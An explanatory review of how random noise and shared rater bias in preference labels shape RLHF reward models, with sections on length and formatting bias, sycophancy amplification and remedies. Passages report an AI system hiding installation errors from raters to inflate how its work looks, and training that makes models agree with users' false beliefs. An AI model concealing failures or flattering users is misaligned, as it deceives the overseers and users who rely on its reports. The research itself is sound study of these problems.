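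Asking the same raters again may not reveal the right ranking either. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two pools, each made up of raters who differ from one another. The pools should produce opposite rankings, but for a fixed number of repeat comparisons per rater, their choices follow exactly the same pattern.

Researchers can estimate how precision varies if they use information from outside the votes. Bakshi and colleagues did this by classifying the models as related or unrelated before looking at the votes, and assuming that all pairs in a class shared one multiplier. They found that people judge related models more decisively than unrelated ones, but because the estimates are relative, they don't show how precise either kind of judgement is.

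### When raters see only part of what happened

In the problems so far, everything the rater needed was on the page, even if it was hard to notice. But an AI system that runs commands or searches the web may do things the rater never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who know what they want and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, but have to guess what happened from a partial record.

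In one example, an AI system installs software and the rater reads only the log. The system can hide error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a program, the system either didn't try to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose, for illustration, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. A rater who sees no message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. To this rater, the hidden failure looks 4.4 units better than the visible one, when it is really 1 unit worse.

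The rater's log odds of choosing the hidden failure are 4.4β, which we can split into the usual two parts:

4.4β = 5.4β + β × (−1)

The shift is 5.4β, so it grows as raters become more precise. Raters choose the hidden failure 90% of the time when β is 0.5 and 99% of the time when β is 1. Making these raters more careful about the log would make the labels worse. Raters who read the same log and make similar guesses share the shift. The loop test wouldn't reveal it, because each rater gives each log one consistent value.

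Lang and colleagues prove that training on such choices rewards a system for how good its behaviour looks. Suppose the record depends only on what happened, with no random variation, and the system that scores best in training is not truly the best. Compared with a truly best system, it must then lead raters to overestimate its work more, for example by hiding errors ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifice some real quality to stop them underestimating its work ("overjustification"), or do both. As an example of overjustification, if a log shows nothing after a successful installation and raters suspect that the system did nothing, the system may learn to produce a long log that they would rather not read.

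Knowing exactly how raters interpret the record isn't always enough to work out their preferences. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was suppressing errors. Suppose a rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 5. The rater might value both cases at 5, or might value the installation at 0 with suppression and 10 without it. The rater would make the same choices either way, so a developer who knows the rater's beliefs and precision perfectly still can't tell whether the rater minds the suppression.

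Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes to the rater's values that leave the average value of every possible record the same, given what the rater believes. Sometimes there are no such changes, so the labels determine the rater's values except for an arbitrary zero point. In that case, small mistakes in the developer's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. Raters' choices also still reveal what they value if random noise blurs events in the record without making any of them indistinguishable, and the raters reason about the noise correctly.

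The researchers tested these ideas in four small simulations with an artificial rater. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four, although in one of those the theory had predicted some ambiguity and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the system still learned to hide errors. The researchers gave this training method the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer would have.

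*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a real case in which people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved. If developers knew what the evaluators had believed, they could interpret the approval as a preference for grasping the ball.

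Since nobody pictures every possible sequence of events, Lang and Forré represent raters' beliefs as judgements about a few features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. This makes it easier to see what the raters' choices leave undetermined. Suppose raters assume that a tidy program works and an untidy one doesn't. Developers can then learn from their choices how much they value tidiness and working code together, but not how much they value each. To learn that, developers would need to show raters programs that the raters believe are tidy but broken, or untidy but working.

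## What do random and shared errors do to a trained model?

Random errors mostly shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. When raters share an error, the reward model can learn to reward it, and training the language model can then make the error larger than it was among the raters.

### Random flips shrink the score gaps

The simplest random error reverses every label with the same probability f, whatever the answers say. If raters would otherwise pick A with probability p, the share of labels favouring A becomes

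(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

As long as f is below one half, flips move this share towards 50% but never past it. Carelessness has the same effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as one who tosses a coin on some comparisons. On average, tossing a coin on 40% of comparisons is equivalent to reversing 20% of the labels.

| Votes for A without flips | Score gap, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
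|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Random flips shrink large score gaps between answers by a larger factor than small ones, so one score per answer can no longer fit all the votes exactly. But every pair has the same flip rate, so the fitted scores still rank the answers in the same order if developers compare all pairs equally often.

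*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that recovers the original gaps from the shrunken ones, given the flip rate. The paper lists social bias among the causes of noise, alongside carelessness and lack of knowledge. But the formula uses the same flip rate for every pair, so it describes only errors that don't favour any particular kind of answer.

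Shrunken gaps between scores make the language model learn less, but don't teach it anything wrong. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. If developers instead generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, the shrinkage makes no difference because only the order of the scores matters.

Smaller gaps also take more labels to detect. For close comparisons, the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the flip rate. A flip rate of 20% requires 2.8 times as many labels as no flipping, 40% requires 25 times as many, and 45% requires 100 times as many.

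### A shift earns its own reward

A shared preference for length, by contrast, adds a bonus to the reward model's scores for longer answers. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the bonus is 0.20, and the reward model scores the longer answer higher every time, even though raters only slightly favored it.

Random flips shrink both this bonus and the reward for quality, so they barely change the balance between the two, but hasty reading can shift it towards the bonus.

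### Experiments that add random noise

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large reward model on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the reward model's scores, added errors to the labels, and trained the smaller model on them with direct preference optimisation. They then counted how often its answers beat those it gave before this training.

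They tried three kinds of noise. One gave every label the same chance of being flipped. The others drew choices from the Bradley–Terry formula or added bell-shaped noise to each answer's score, and both concentrate errors on close pairs. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm. Below a 30% error rate, 10 more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the number of labels needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches one half.

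None of these errors favoured a particular kind of answer, so the experiment did not test bias. Bias would also have been hard to detect, because the reward model used as ground truth had learned from human labels, including any bias the raters shared.

Reward models also tolerated a lot of random error in newer experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the training ratings with random ones, then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better answer.

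| Ratings replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

The same paper found almost no loss from a systematic shift in the ratings. It describes the shift as a calibration error, which concerns how raters use the scale. The shift doesn't reward length, formatting or any other feature, so the result doesn't test for that kind of bias.

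*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so errors were again most common on close pairs. Although 33.6% of the labels were wrong, the scaling trend seen with clean labels still held, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more samples are needed before the noise averages out.

### Does standard accuracy reveal the damage?

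In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs on which its choice differed from the clean model's |
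|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy did. Wu estimates that the gap halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Random flips should cause some shrinkage. If a model fitted the label probabilities exactly, its average gap would halve at or before a flip rate of 25%, so Gemma's scores don't closely match this prediction.

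Accuracy falls slowly partly because it depends only on which score is higher, and partly because the test labels are also noisy. Wu reports that researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and infers from this that 10–15% of labels are noise. But if two people err independently and equally often, 63% agreement means each is wrong about 24% of the time. With that much noise in the test labels, a real 10-point loss in accuracy would appear as a loss of about 5 points.

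To see whether the damage mattered, Wu had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu then took the answer each reward model scored highest and scored it with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. Selecting with clean scores improved the result by 0.335 points on that model's scale. The improvement shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption it was effectively zero. Yet for every corrupted model, the top score rose as the number of answers increased. The maximum of a larger set of numbers tends to be higher, so a rising score is not evidence of improvement.

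Statistical tests comparing one corrupted model with a clean one detected 10% corruption in 64% of attempts and 20% corruption in every attempt. However, developers rarely have a model they know to be clean.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by score gap. Reversing the labels on pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on pairs with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Gao and colleagues found no such harm from errors on close pairs, but their noise left each close pair slightly more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, as a strong shared bias might do on pairs where the difference in quality is hard to see. Because the reversals weren't tied to a feature such as length, they don't show what a model learns from a particular bias.

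The mild effect of reversing the clearest pairs is puzzling. Wang and colleagues point out that a label changes a model's scores most when it strongly contradicts them, which suggests that these reversals should do a lot of harm. Wu suggests that the model learns mostly from close pairs, but the result needs replication.

Random errors in the labels can also leave a directional error in the model, even if the raters have no bias. At 50% corruption, DeBERTa still tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). Wu contrasts this with 0.16 for the clean model, but that figure is a different kind of correlation. By that measure, the correlation rose to 0.29 at 30% corruption and fell back to 0.15 at 50%. Since labels reversed half the time carry no information about length, the tendency presumably comes from the network's earlier training or from the set-up.

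Held-out accuracy is an even worse check for shared bias. If raters favour longer responses in both the training and the test labels, a reward model that learns the same preference will score better on the test.

### Adding a bias on purpose

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of labels biased in one direction. They removed answers containing lists or bold text from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the label always favouring the formatted one, and tested the resulting reward models on 200 similar pairs for each format.

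| Biased pairs added | Model prefers the list | Model prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists by 20 points. By contrast, reversing 10% of labels at random lowered the accuracy of Wu's model by less than one point. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn. The original data contained no lists, so no other label contradicted the added pairs, and those pairs differed only in format. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other labels could weaken the effect of 100 biased ones.

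The researchers then trained language models against these reward models. Direct preference optimisation increased the use of bold text and lists, even with the baseline reward model. Methods that repeatedly score new answers from the language model during training increased it further. The first round of one such method, using a third of the prompts, produced about as much bias as ordinary training on all of them. The researchers' explanation is that adding bullet points is easier for a model than improving the content of its answers.

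Other studies report the same pattern with biases that nobody added. In examples from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two language models used more words, bold text and paragraph breaks after training with an ordinary reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 study in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that image classifiers can similarly exaggerate the links between gender and activity in their training pictures. The size of that effect depends on the classifier's capacity and how long it trains, and doesn't rise steadily with the amount of data.

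*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with their training labels. When only one answer in a training pair had a structured format such as a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. The reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of test pairs. Much of this increase may come from how the test pairs were made. The training answers differed in many ways, but the test answers were rewritten to differ mainly in structure, so even a small bonus for structure can decide almost every test pair. People also tended to prefer the structured versions, and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of these pairs.

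Jargon is a clearer example of a harmful bias. The training labels favoured it only 54.4% of the time, but on the jargon test pairs the models disagreed with the majority of three people more than half the time. However, the test answers were extreme, such as one that rewrote a remark about healthy blood pressure in terms of "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the training data may contain few answers like that.

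### When does training amplify sycophancy?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training increases a bias towards agreement. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and raters choose between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. If one score per answer fits the raters' choices, the agreeing answer's average score advantage equals the raters' average log odds of choosing it. When that average is positive, mild optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

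The average log odds in favour of agreement can be positive even if raters usually favour the truth, because a few strong preferences for agreement can outweigh many weak preferences for correction. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, raters pick the correction over the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and in the tenth they pick the agreeing answer 95% of the time. Agreeing answers get exactly half the votes overall, but the average log odds are 0.9 × (−0.20) + 0.1 × 2.94 = +0.11, so mild optimisation increases agreement.

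Under stronger optimisation, the average of e^(score/λ) is what matters, and it depends heavily on the highest-scoring answers. A few very high-scoring answers that agree with the user can then increase sycophancy, even if corrections score higher on average.

In the simplest case, agreeing answers get a fixed bonus b but otherwise have the same spread of scores as corrections. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(b/λ). Suppose the untrained model agrees 30% of the time and raters choose agreement over an otherwise equal correction 55% of the time, so b is 0.20. The trained model then agrees 76% of the time if λ is 0.1 and 96% of the time if λ is 0.05. The model can become much more biased than the raters because training keeps moving it towards higher scores until the penalty outweighs the gain.

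The result also depends on how often the model agrees at the start. An agreement rate of only 1% rises to 7% when λ is 0.1. Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident in its own knowledge has little agreement to amplify.

They tested the theory on factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set produced more sycophancy. This supports the link from scores to behaviour, but the experiment did not measure the raters whose labels trained the reward models.

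Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Using separate raters would weaken this effect, but raters who hold a common misconception would still favour answers that agree with it.

### A small bonus when choosing the best of n answers

Selection alone can amplify a bias. In a simple example, a user states a false belief and the model writes n answers, each with a 30% chance of agreeing. Each answer gets a quality score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if it agrees. The reward model gives no credit for being right, perhaps because raters couldn't check the claim. If one point of score adds 2 to the log odds of a rater's choice, the bonus corresponds to raters choosing an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time.

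For n of 4 or more, the chance that the highest-scoring answer is a correction is almost exactly 0.7 × 0.97ⁿ. The factor is 0.97 because each answer has a 3% chance of agreeing and scoring above 1, and no correction can score that high. The last column gives approximate figures for bell-shaped quality scores with the same standard deviation.

| Number of answers (n) | Selected answer agrees, even spread | Selected answer agrees, bell-shaped spread |
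|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 38% | 38% |
| 16 | 57% | 44% |
| 64 | 90% | 49% |

Amplification is slower with the bell-shaped spread because an excellent correction can still outscore every agreeing answer. Without the bonus, the figure stays at 30% for every n. The selected answers also improve in other ways as n grows, which could make the increase in agreement easy to miss.

### When a model does better than its labels

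Models can also be more accurate than the labels that trained them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced three-quarters of the ratings with random ones, which would leave at most about 62.5% pointing the right way. The reward model trained on these ratings was right on 72.2% of RewardBench pairs. The comparison is only rough, since those pairs may be easier than the training pairs, but such an improvement is plausible because random errors partly cancel across similar pairs. Gao and colleagues similarly found that training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, and the trained model beat the original more than half the time. When half were wrong, training made the model worse.

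Optimisation can also improve on raters who favour the truth only slightly. In the example with λ at 0.1, if raters choose corrections 55% of the time, training lowers the model's rate of agreement from 30% to about 5%. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues found that selecting from more answers reduced sycophancy on prompts where corrections scored higher on average.

This improvement depends on raters tending to prefer the better answer on each kind of question. Raters who usually favor responses that correct the user may still favor agreement when the user's mistake is common. A model trained on their labels can then become more accurate on most questions but more sycophantic when users make common mistakes.

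## Which remedies reduce noise, and which reduce bias?

Collecting more labels or taking a majority vote averages out random error but leaves a shared bias in place. Neither changes any term in η + βΔ. Developers can pay raters to be more careful, which should raise their precision (β), or choose comparisons with larger differences in quality (Δ). Reducing the shift (η), or correcting for it afterwards, is harder.

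Sun and colleagues suggest raising Δ by comparing answers to different requests. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the mathematics doesn't require both answers to address the same request. If quality follows a bell curve and varies as much between requests as between answers to one request, the average gap in quality is about 41% larger, so it outweighs a fixed shift more often. But raters may have new biases in these comparisons, such as favouring the answer to the more interesting request.

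### Paying raters to be careful

Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as one who tosses a coin on some comparisons, and ask how a company could detect carelessness and pay raters to avoid it. The company can't see q, the share of comparisons that a rater treats with care, so it has to estimate q from the labels.

The usual way to check whether raters are careful is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs, but this works badly when careful people disagree. Suppose 70% of careful raters and 70% of experts would pick answer A. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four public datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checks to tell two such raters apart. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, checking that rater's work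 could take so much of the expert's time that the company might as well have the expert do the labelling.

They propose giving raters some pairs twice instead. If careful raters repeat 90% of their choices, the two raters above would repeat 90% and 82%, and distinguishing between those raters would take roughly a fiftieth as many checks. The advantage is smaller if careful raters often change their minds. If careful raters repeated only 68% of their choices, the rate found in the three-day repeat test, the two raters would repeat 68% and 64.4%.

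The company then ties pay to the results. In the model, a rater weighs the pay against the effort of being careful, and the company weighs the value of better labels against their cost. Liu and colleagues compare two contracts with an ideal one, in which the company can see q directly. A bonus contract adds a fixed sum if enough repeated choices match, while a linear contract raises pay steadily with the share that match. With n checks, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract and 1/n under the linear contract, which is the best rate any contract can achieve. Quadrupling the checks would therefore cut the loss to about a quarter under the linear contract, but only to a little under half under the bonus contract. The bonus does worse because it mainly motivates raters who are close to the threshold.

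All this assumes that careless raters guess. A rater who always picks the longer answer would answer every repeated comparison the same way, with almost no effort, and collect full pay under either contract. Paying for consistency could therefore encourage shortcuts, and if many raters took the same one, random error would become shared bias. An expert's checks would catch this unless the expert uses the same shortcut.

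### Trusting some labels less than others

Developers can also change how much each label counts, rather than how raters behave. *Relatively Rational* estimates each rater's precision together with the options' scores. If two raters value the options the same way but one's log odds are twice as large on every pair, that rater is twice as precise. The method needs no test questions, but it can find only the ratio between raters' precisions, and it assumes that raters have the same values. If they also share a bias, it becomes part of the scores, and the raters who follow it most consistently appear the most precise.

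Other methods give each label its own weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the formula

P(recorded label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

where p is the model's estimate of the chance that the true preference matches the label. A weight w of 1 gives ordinary training. A weight between ½ and 1 reduces the label's influence, ½ removes it, and a lower weight treats the label as reversed. With a separate weight for every comparison, almost any scores could fit the data, so the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable. It then reduces the weights of the minority that don't fit.

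That assumption fails on pairs where raters share a bias. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and retraining the model with those estimates as weights. Suppose a model trained on biased labels rates the longer of two answers as 90% likely to be better, and the method's initial estimate is that 90% of labels are correct. By Bayes' rule, a label for the longer answer is then about 99% likely to be correct, and a label for the shorter one only 50%. The retraining step would discount the labels that could have corrected the bias, much as filtering out dissenters would.

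Disagreement between raters is also a poor guide to bias, because a strong shared bias produces unanimous labels. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object that standard methods treat contested pairs like unanimous ones. That is a fair complaint about noise, but it doesn't address shared bias. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues let the chance of a reversed label depend on the comparison, which is more realistic than using one rate for all comparisons. But we still need outside information to tell whether many of a comparison's labels were reversed or raters really prefer the answer those labels favor.

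Some evidence suggests that methods built for random errors work poorly on errors tied to particular features. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested such errors in simulated control tasks, and in some settings a leading noise-robust method performed significantly worse. These results may not hold for language models.

### Lowering β when a choice looks biased

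*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match the rater's true preferences. According to Horter and colleagues, the adjustment lowers β on comparisons that seem hard to judge. Singhal and colleagues tested it where raters were likely to be unreliable, and the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models produced by existing methods.

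Giving a model the value of β for each pair can weaken a shared bias without removing it. Suppose length adds 0.3 to the log odds on every pair, while better accuracy adds 2 on easy pairs and only 0.2 on hard ones. An ordinary model trained on equal numbers of both gives length about 27% as much weight as accuracy. A model given β relies mostly on the easy pairs, which lowers the figure to about 16%. It would fall to zero only if raters stopped favouring length on easy pairs.

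Horter and colleagues go further by looking at which answer the rater chose. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The precision for that label is then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before β falls below one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

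They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too much on the first piece of information they see. For each question, they paired the correct answer with one that a biased person would give. They simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, and used them to train a reward model and then a language model. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer on the larger dataset.

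| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed β | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model got 42.4% right before any of this training, so the adjusted version improved even though most of the labels it was trained on were wrong. Results on a smaller dataset were in the same direction, but that test had only 21 questions.

When three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the correct answer scores higher only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. A fixed β failed because it is the same for every label, so changing its value only rescales the scores. Lowering β for a whole question has the same limitation, because it affects both sides equally. Horter and colleagues can reverse a biased majority because they give its labels a lower β than the minority's. This works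 only if the judge separates biased choices from correct ones clearly enough. With the settings above, D values of 0.6 for biased choices and 0.4 for correct ones give a ratio of only 2.7, and the biased answer still wins.

The result therefore depends on who decides what counts as a bias. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find the biases that the judge consistently got the wrong way round, and reversed its verdicts on those. After this correction, the judge picked the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time on the larger dataset. Models improved by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised best, and by at most one point on the four where its accuracy was below 55%. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ.

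For ordinary chatbot answers, there is rarely an answer key to show whether a rater's preference is a mistake. A language model judge that treats every choice of a longer answer as suspect will discount people who had good reason to want more detail. The judge may also have the same biases as the raters, since language models pick up human biases in training. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy but doesn't extend to a preference for bullet points.

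### What extra measurements can reveal

Since labels alone can't separate quality from shift, developers need to record something else.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same pair again | Random error | Any stable bias |
| The same pair with the order swapped | A habit of favouring one position | Biases about the answers themselves |
| Pairs with a known better answer | Precision and shift | Matters of taste, and mistakes in the answer key |
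| Stated confidence | Comparisons the rater finds hard | Confident mistakes |
| Response time | Strength of preference, if raters are equally cautious | A shared bias |

Pairs with known answers are the most informative. Suppose raters choose correctly 75% of the time when the longer answer is better and 55% of the time when it is worse, on pairs that are otherwise equally hard. The log odds of a correct choice are 1.10 and 0.20. Half their sum, 0.65, is the effect of quality (βΔ), and half their difference, 0.45, is the shift towards length (η). With 400 labels of each type, the margin of error on the shift would be about 0.15. Developers could then subtract the length bonus from the reward model's scores, though the shift may differ on questions where nobody knows the answer.

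Correcting a shift by modelling evaluators' beliefs may not require an exact model of those beliefs. Lang and Forré define a looser requirement, belief model covering. Their preliminary proposal is to meet it using the internal representations of large pretrained models.

Confidence ratings are cheaper, and AISI distinguishes two ways to weight labels with them. Developers could give less weight to choices that a rater is unsure about, which mostly addresses random error. Or they could give less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. This second method could also catch raters who are confidently wrong, but it requires questions with known answers.

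### Response times

A rater who chooses quickly may have a stronger preference than one who hesitates. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of a pool of raters, even if they are anonymous and each makes only one choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology. A rater accumulates evidence over time, starting from zero. The total fluctuates randomly but drifts at an average rate v, which is how much more the rater values A than B. The rater picks A when the total reaches +b and B when it reaches −b, so b is the amount of evidence the rater requires before deciding.

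The probability of choosing A works out as 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a precision of 2b. Choices depend only on b multiplied by v, so they can't distinguish a rater with strong preferences from one who is simply more cautious. Response times can, because the average time to decide is

(b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With the same boundary, a stronger preference means a faster choice.

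In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 3, so B has the higher average benefit. If b is 1.5, A still wins 57% of the votes, but A's supporters take an average of 1.36 units of time to choose, while B's supporters take only 0.50.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, multiply each value by a weight that depends on the response time, and take the average. They prove that for a given b, only one smooth set of weights makes this average match the true preference at every strength. In the example, the weights average about 1.1 for A's supporters and 3.0 for B's. The estimate is −0.6, which correctly favours B.

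The weights depend on b, which the researchers estimate from the fastest responses. Even a rater with a strong preference takes some time to reach a distant boundary, so the rarity of very fast choices shows how far away it is. They calculate L(λ), the average of e^(−λt) over all response times t, using a λ so large that slow responses hardly count. The boundary is then approximately

b ≈ [log L(λ) − log L(4λ)] / √(2λ)

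Using the difference between two values of λ cancels the main error, which comes from not knowing how strong the raters' preferences are.

In simulations, the choice-only method's error stopped shrinking as the sample grew, while the response-time method's error kept falling. The researchers also tested both methods on 13,793 real decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. The choice-only estimate pointed about 6.5 degrees away from that average, and the response-time estimate about 3.6 degrees. Both estimates were close to the average, so the practical gain was modest.

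The method depends on raters sharing the same boundary. Suppose two raters both prefer A by 0.5, but the hasty one has a boundary of 1 and the careful one a boundary of 2. On average, the hasty rater decides in 0.92 units of time and the careful one in 3.05. A method that assumes equal boundaries would attribute this difference to a stronger preference and give the hasty rater's choices more weight. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time, and discuss possible adjustments. AISI also cites research suggesting that people should ideally make very hard choices quickly, as well as very easy ones, so a rater who gives up on a hard comparison would look like one with a strong preference.

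Another complication is that the time someone takes to choose between two 600-word answers may depend mostly on how fast they read. The researchers discuss an adjustment for time spent on things other than deciding, but no standard preference dataset records response times, so they couldn't test the method on AI answers.

Even if it works there, it would correct for differences in how strongly people feel, but not for shared bias. The running total starts at zero, so the model can't represent a rater who leans towards one answer before reading. If everyone quickly picks the longer answer out of habit, the method treats this as a strong preference for it. Response times could still hint at such a lean. Under the model, a rater who saw one pair many times would take equally long on average to choose A as to choose B. If choices of the longer answer were consistently faster, the rater may have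 been leaning towards it from the start.

### Does help for judges remove their bias?

Developers can also give people more help with judging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI system's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that they were usually but not always right.

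In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, then asked GPT-3.5 about them and could revise their answers. Half first read AI-written arguments for both options. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by always accepting GPT-3.5's answer.

Their stated probabilities show how much of the change was deference. The log odds they gave to the AI system's answer rose by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. In terms of η + βΔ, they shifted by about 1.16 towards the AI system's answer whether or not it was right, and by only about 0.36 in response to the truth. The 0.36 may be an overestimate, because GPT-3.5 sometimes argued for the right option during the conversation after getting the question wrong beforehand.

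Reading both arguments reduced the average movement towards the AI system's answer from 1.60 to 1.07. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly (73% compared with 69%), but participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the AI system got wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs replication, but it is still the best evidence in either experiment that help can reduce a shift.

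Telling participants about a £6 bonus made no significant difference. They would get it only if an AI system that imitated their questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, and nobody's did. Because the bonus didn't depend on participants' own accuracy, this result is only weak evidence about ordinary incentives.

The second experiment gave people much more time and money. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer first, and half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, so better guidance might have worked.

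Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for every correct answer. Some trust in a system that is usually right is sensible, but careful research should, on average, lower confidence in its wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the system's claims, even if its conclusion was wrong. More effort can therefore strengthen a bias if people use it to look for confirmation.

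Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and got 73% right. The two best scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the AI system's answer helps, but this remedy would be easy to test. In the published version (2026), the researchers caution that their results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tried.

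### A debate that tolerates some systematic errors

Hilton and Irving of UK AISI propose accepting that people have systematic biases and designing the procedure around them. They start from debate, in which one AI system argues that a statement is true and another tries to refute it. The debaters break the problem into small questions, and people answer some of these. If people's answers are only noisy, asking enough times can average out the errors. If people are consistently wrong about a question, the procedure needs an argument that doesn't depend on that question.

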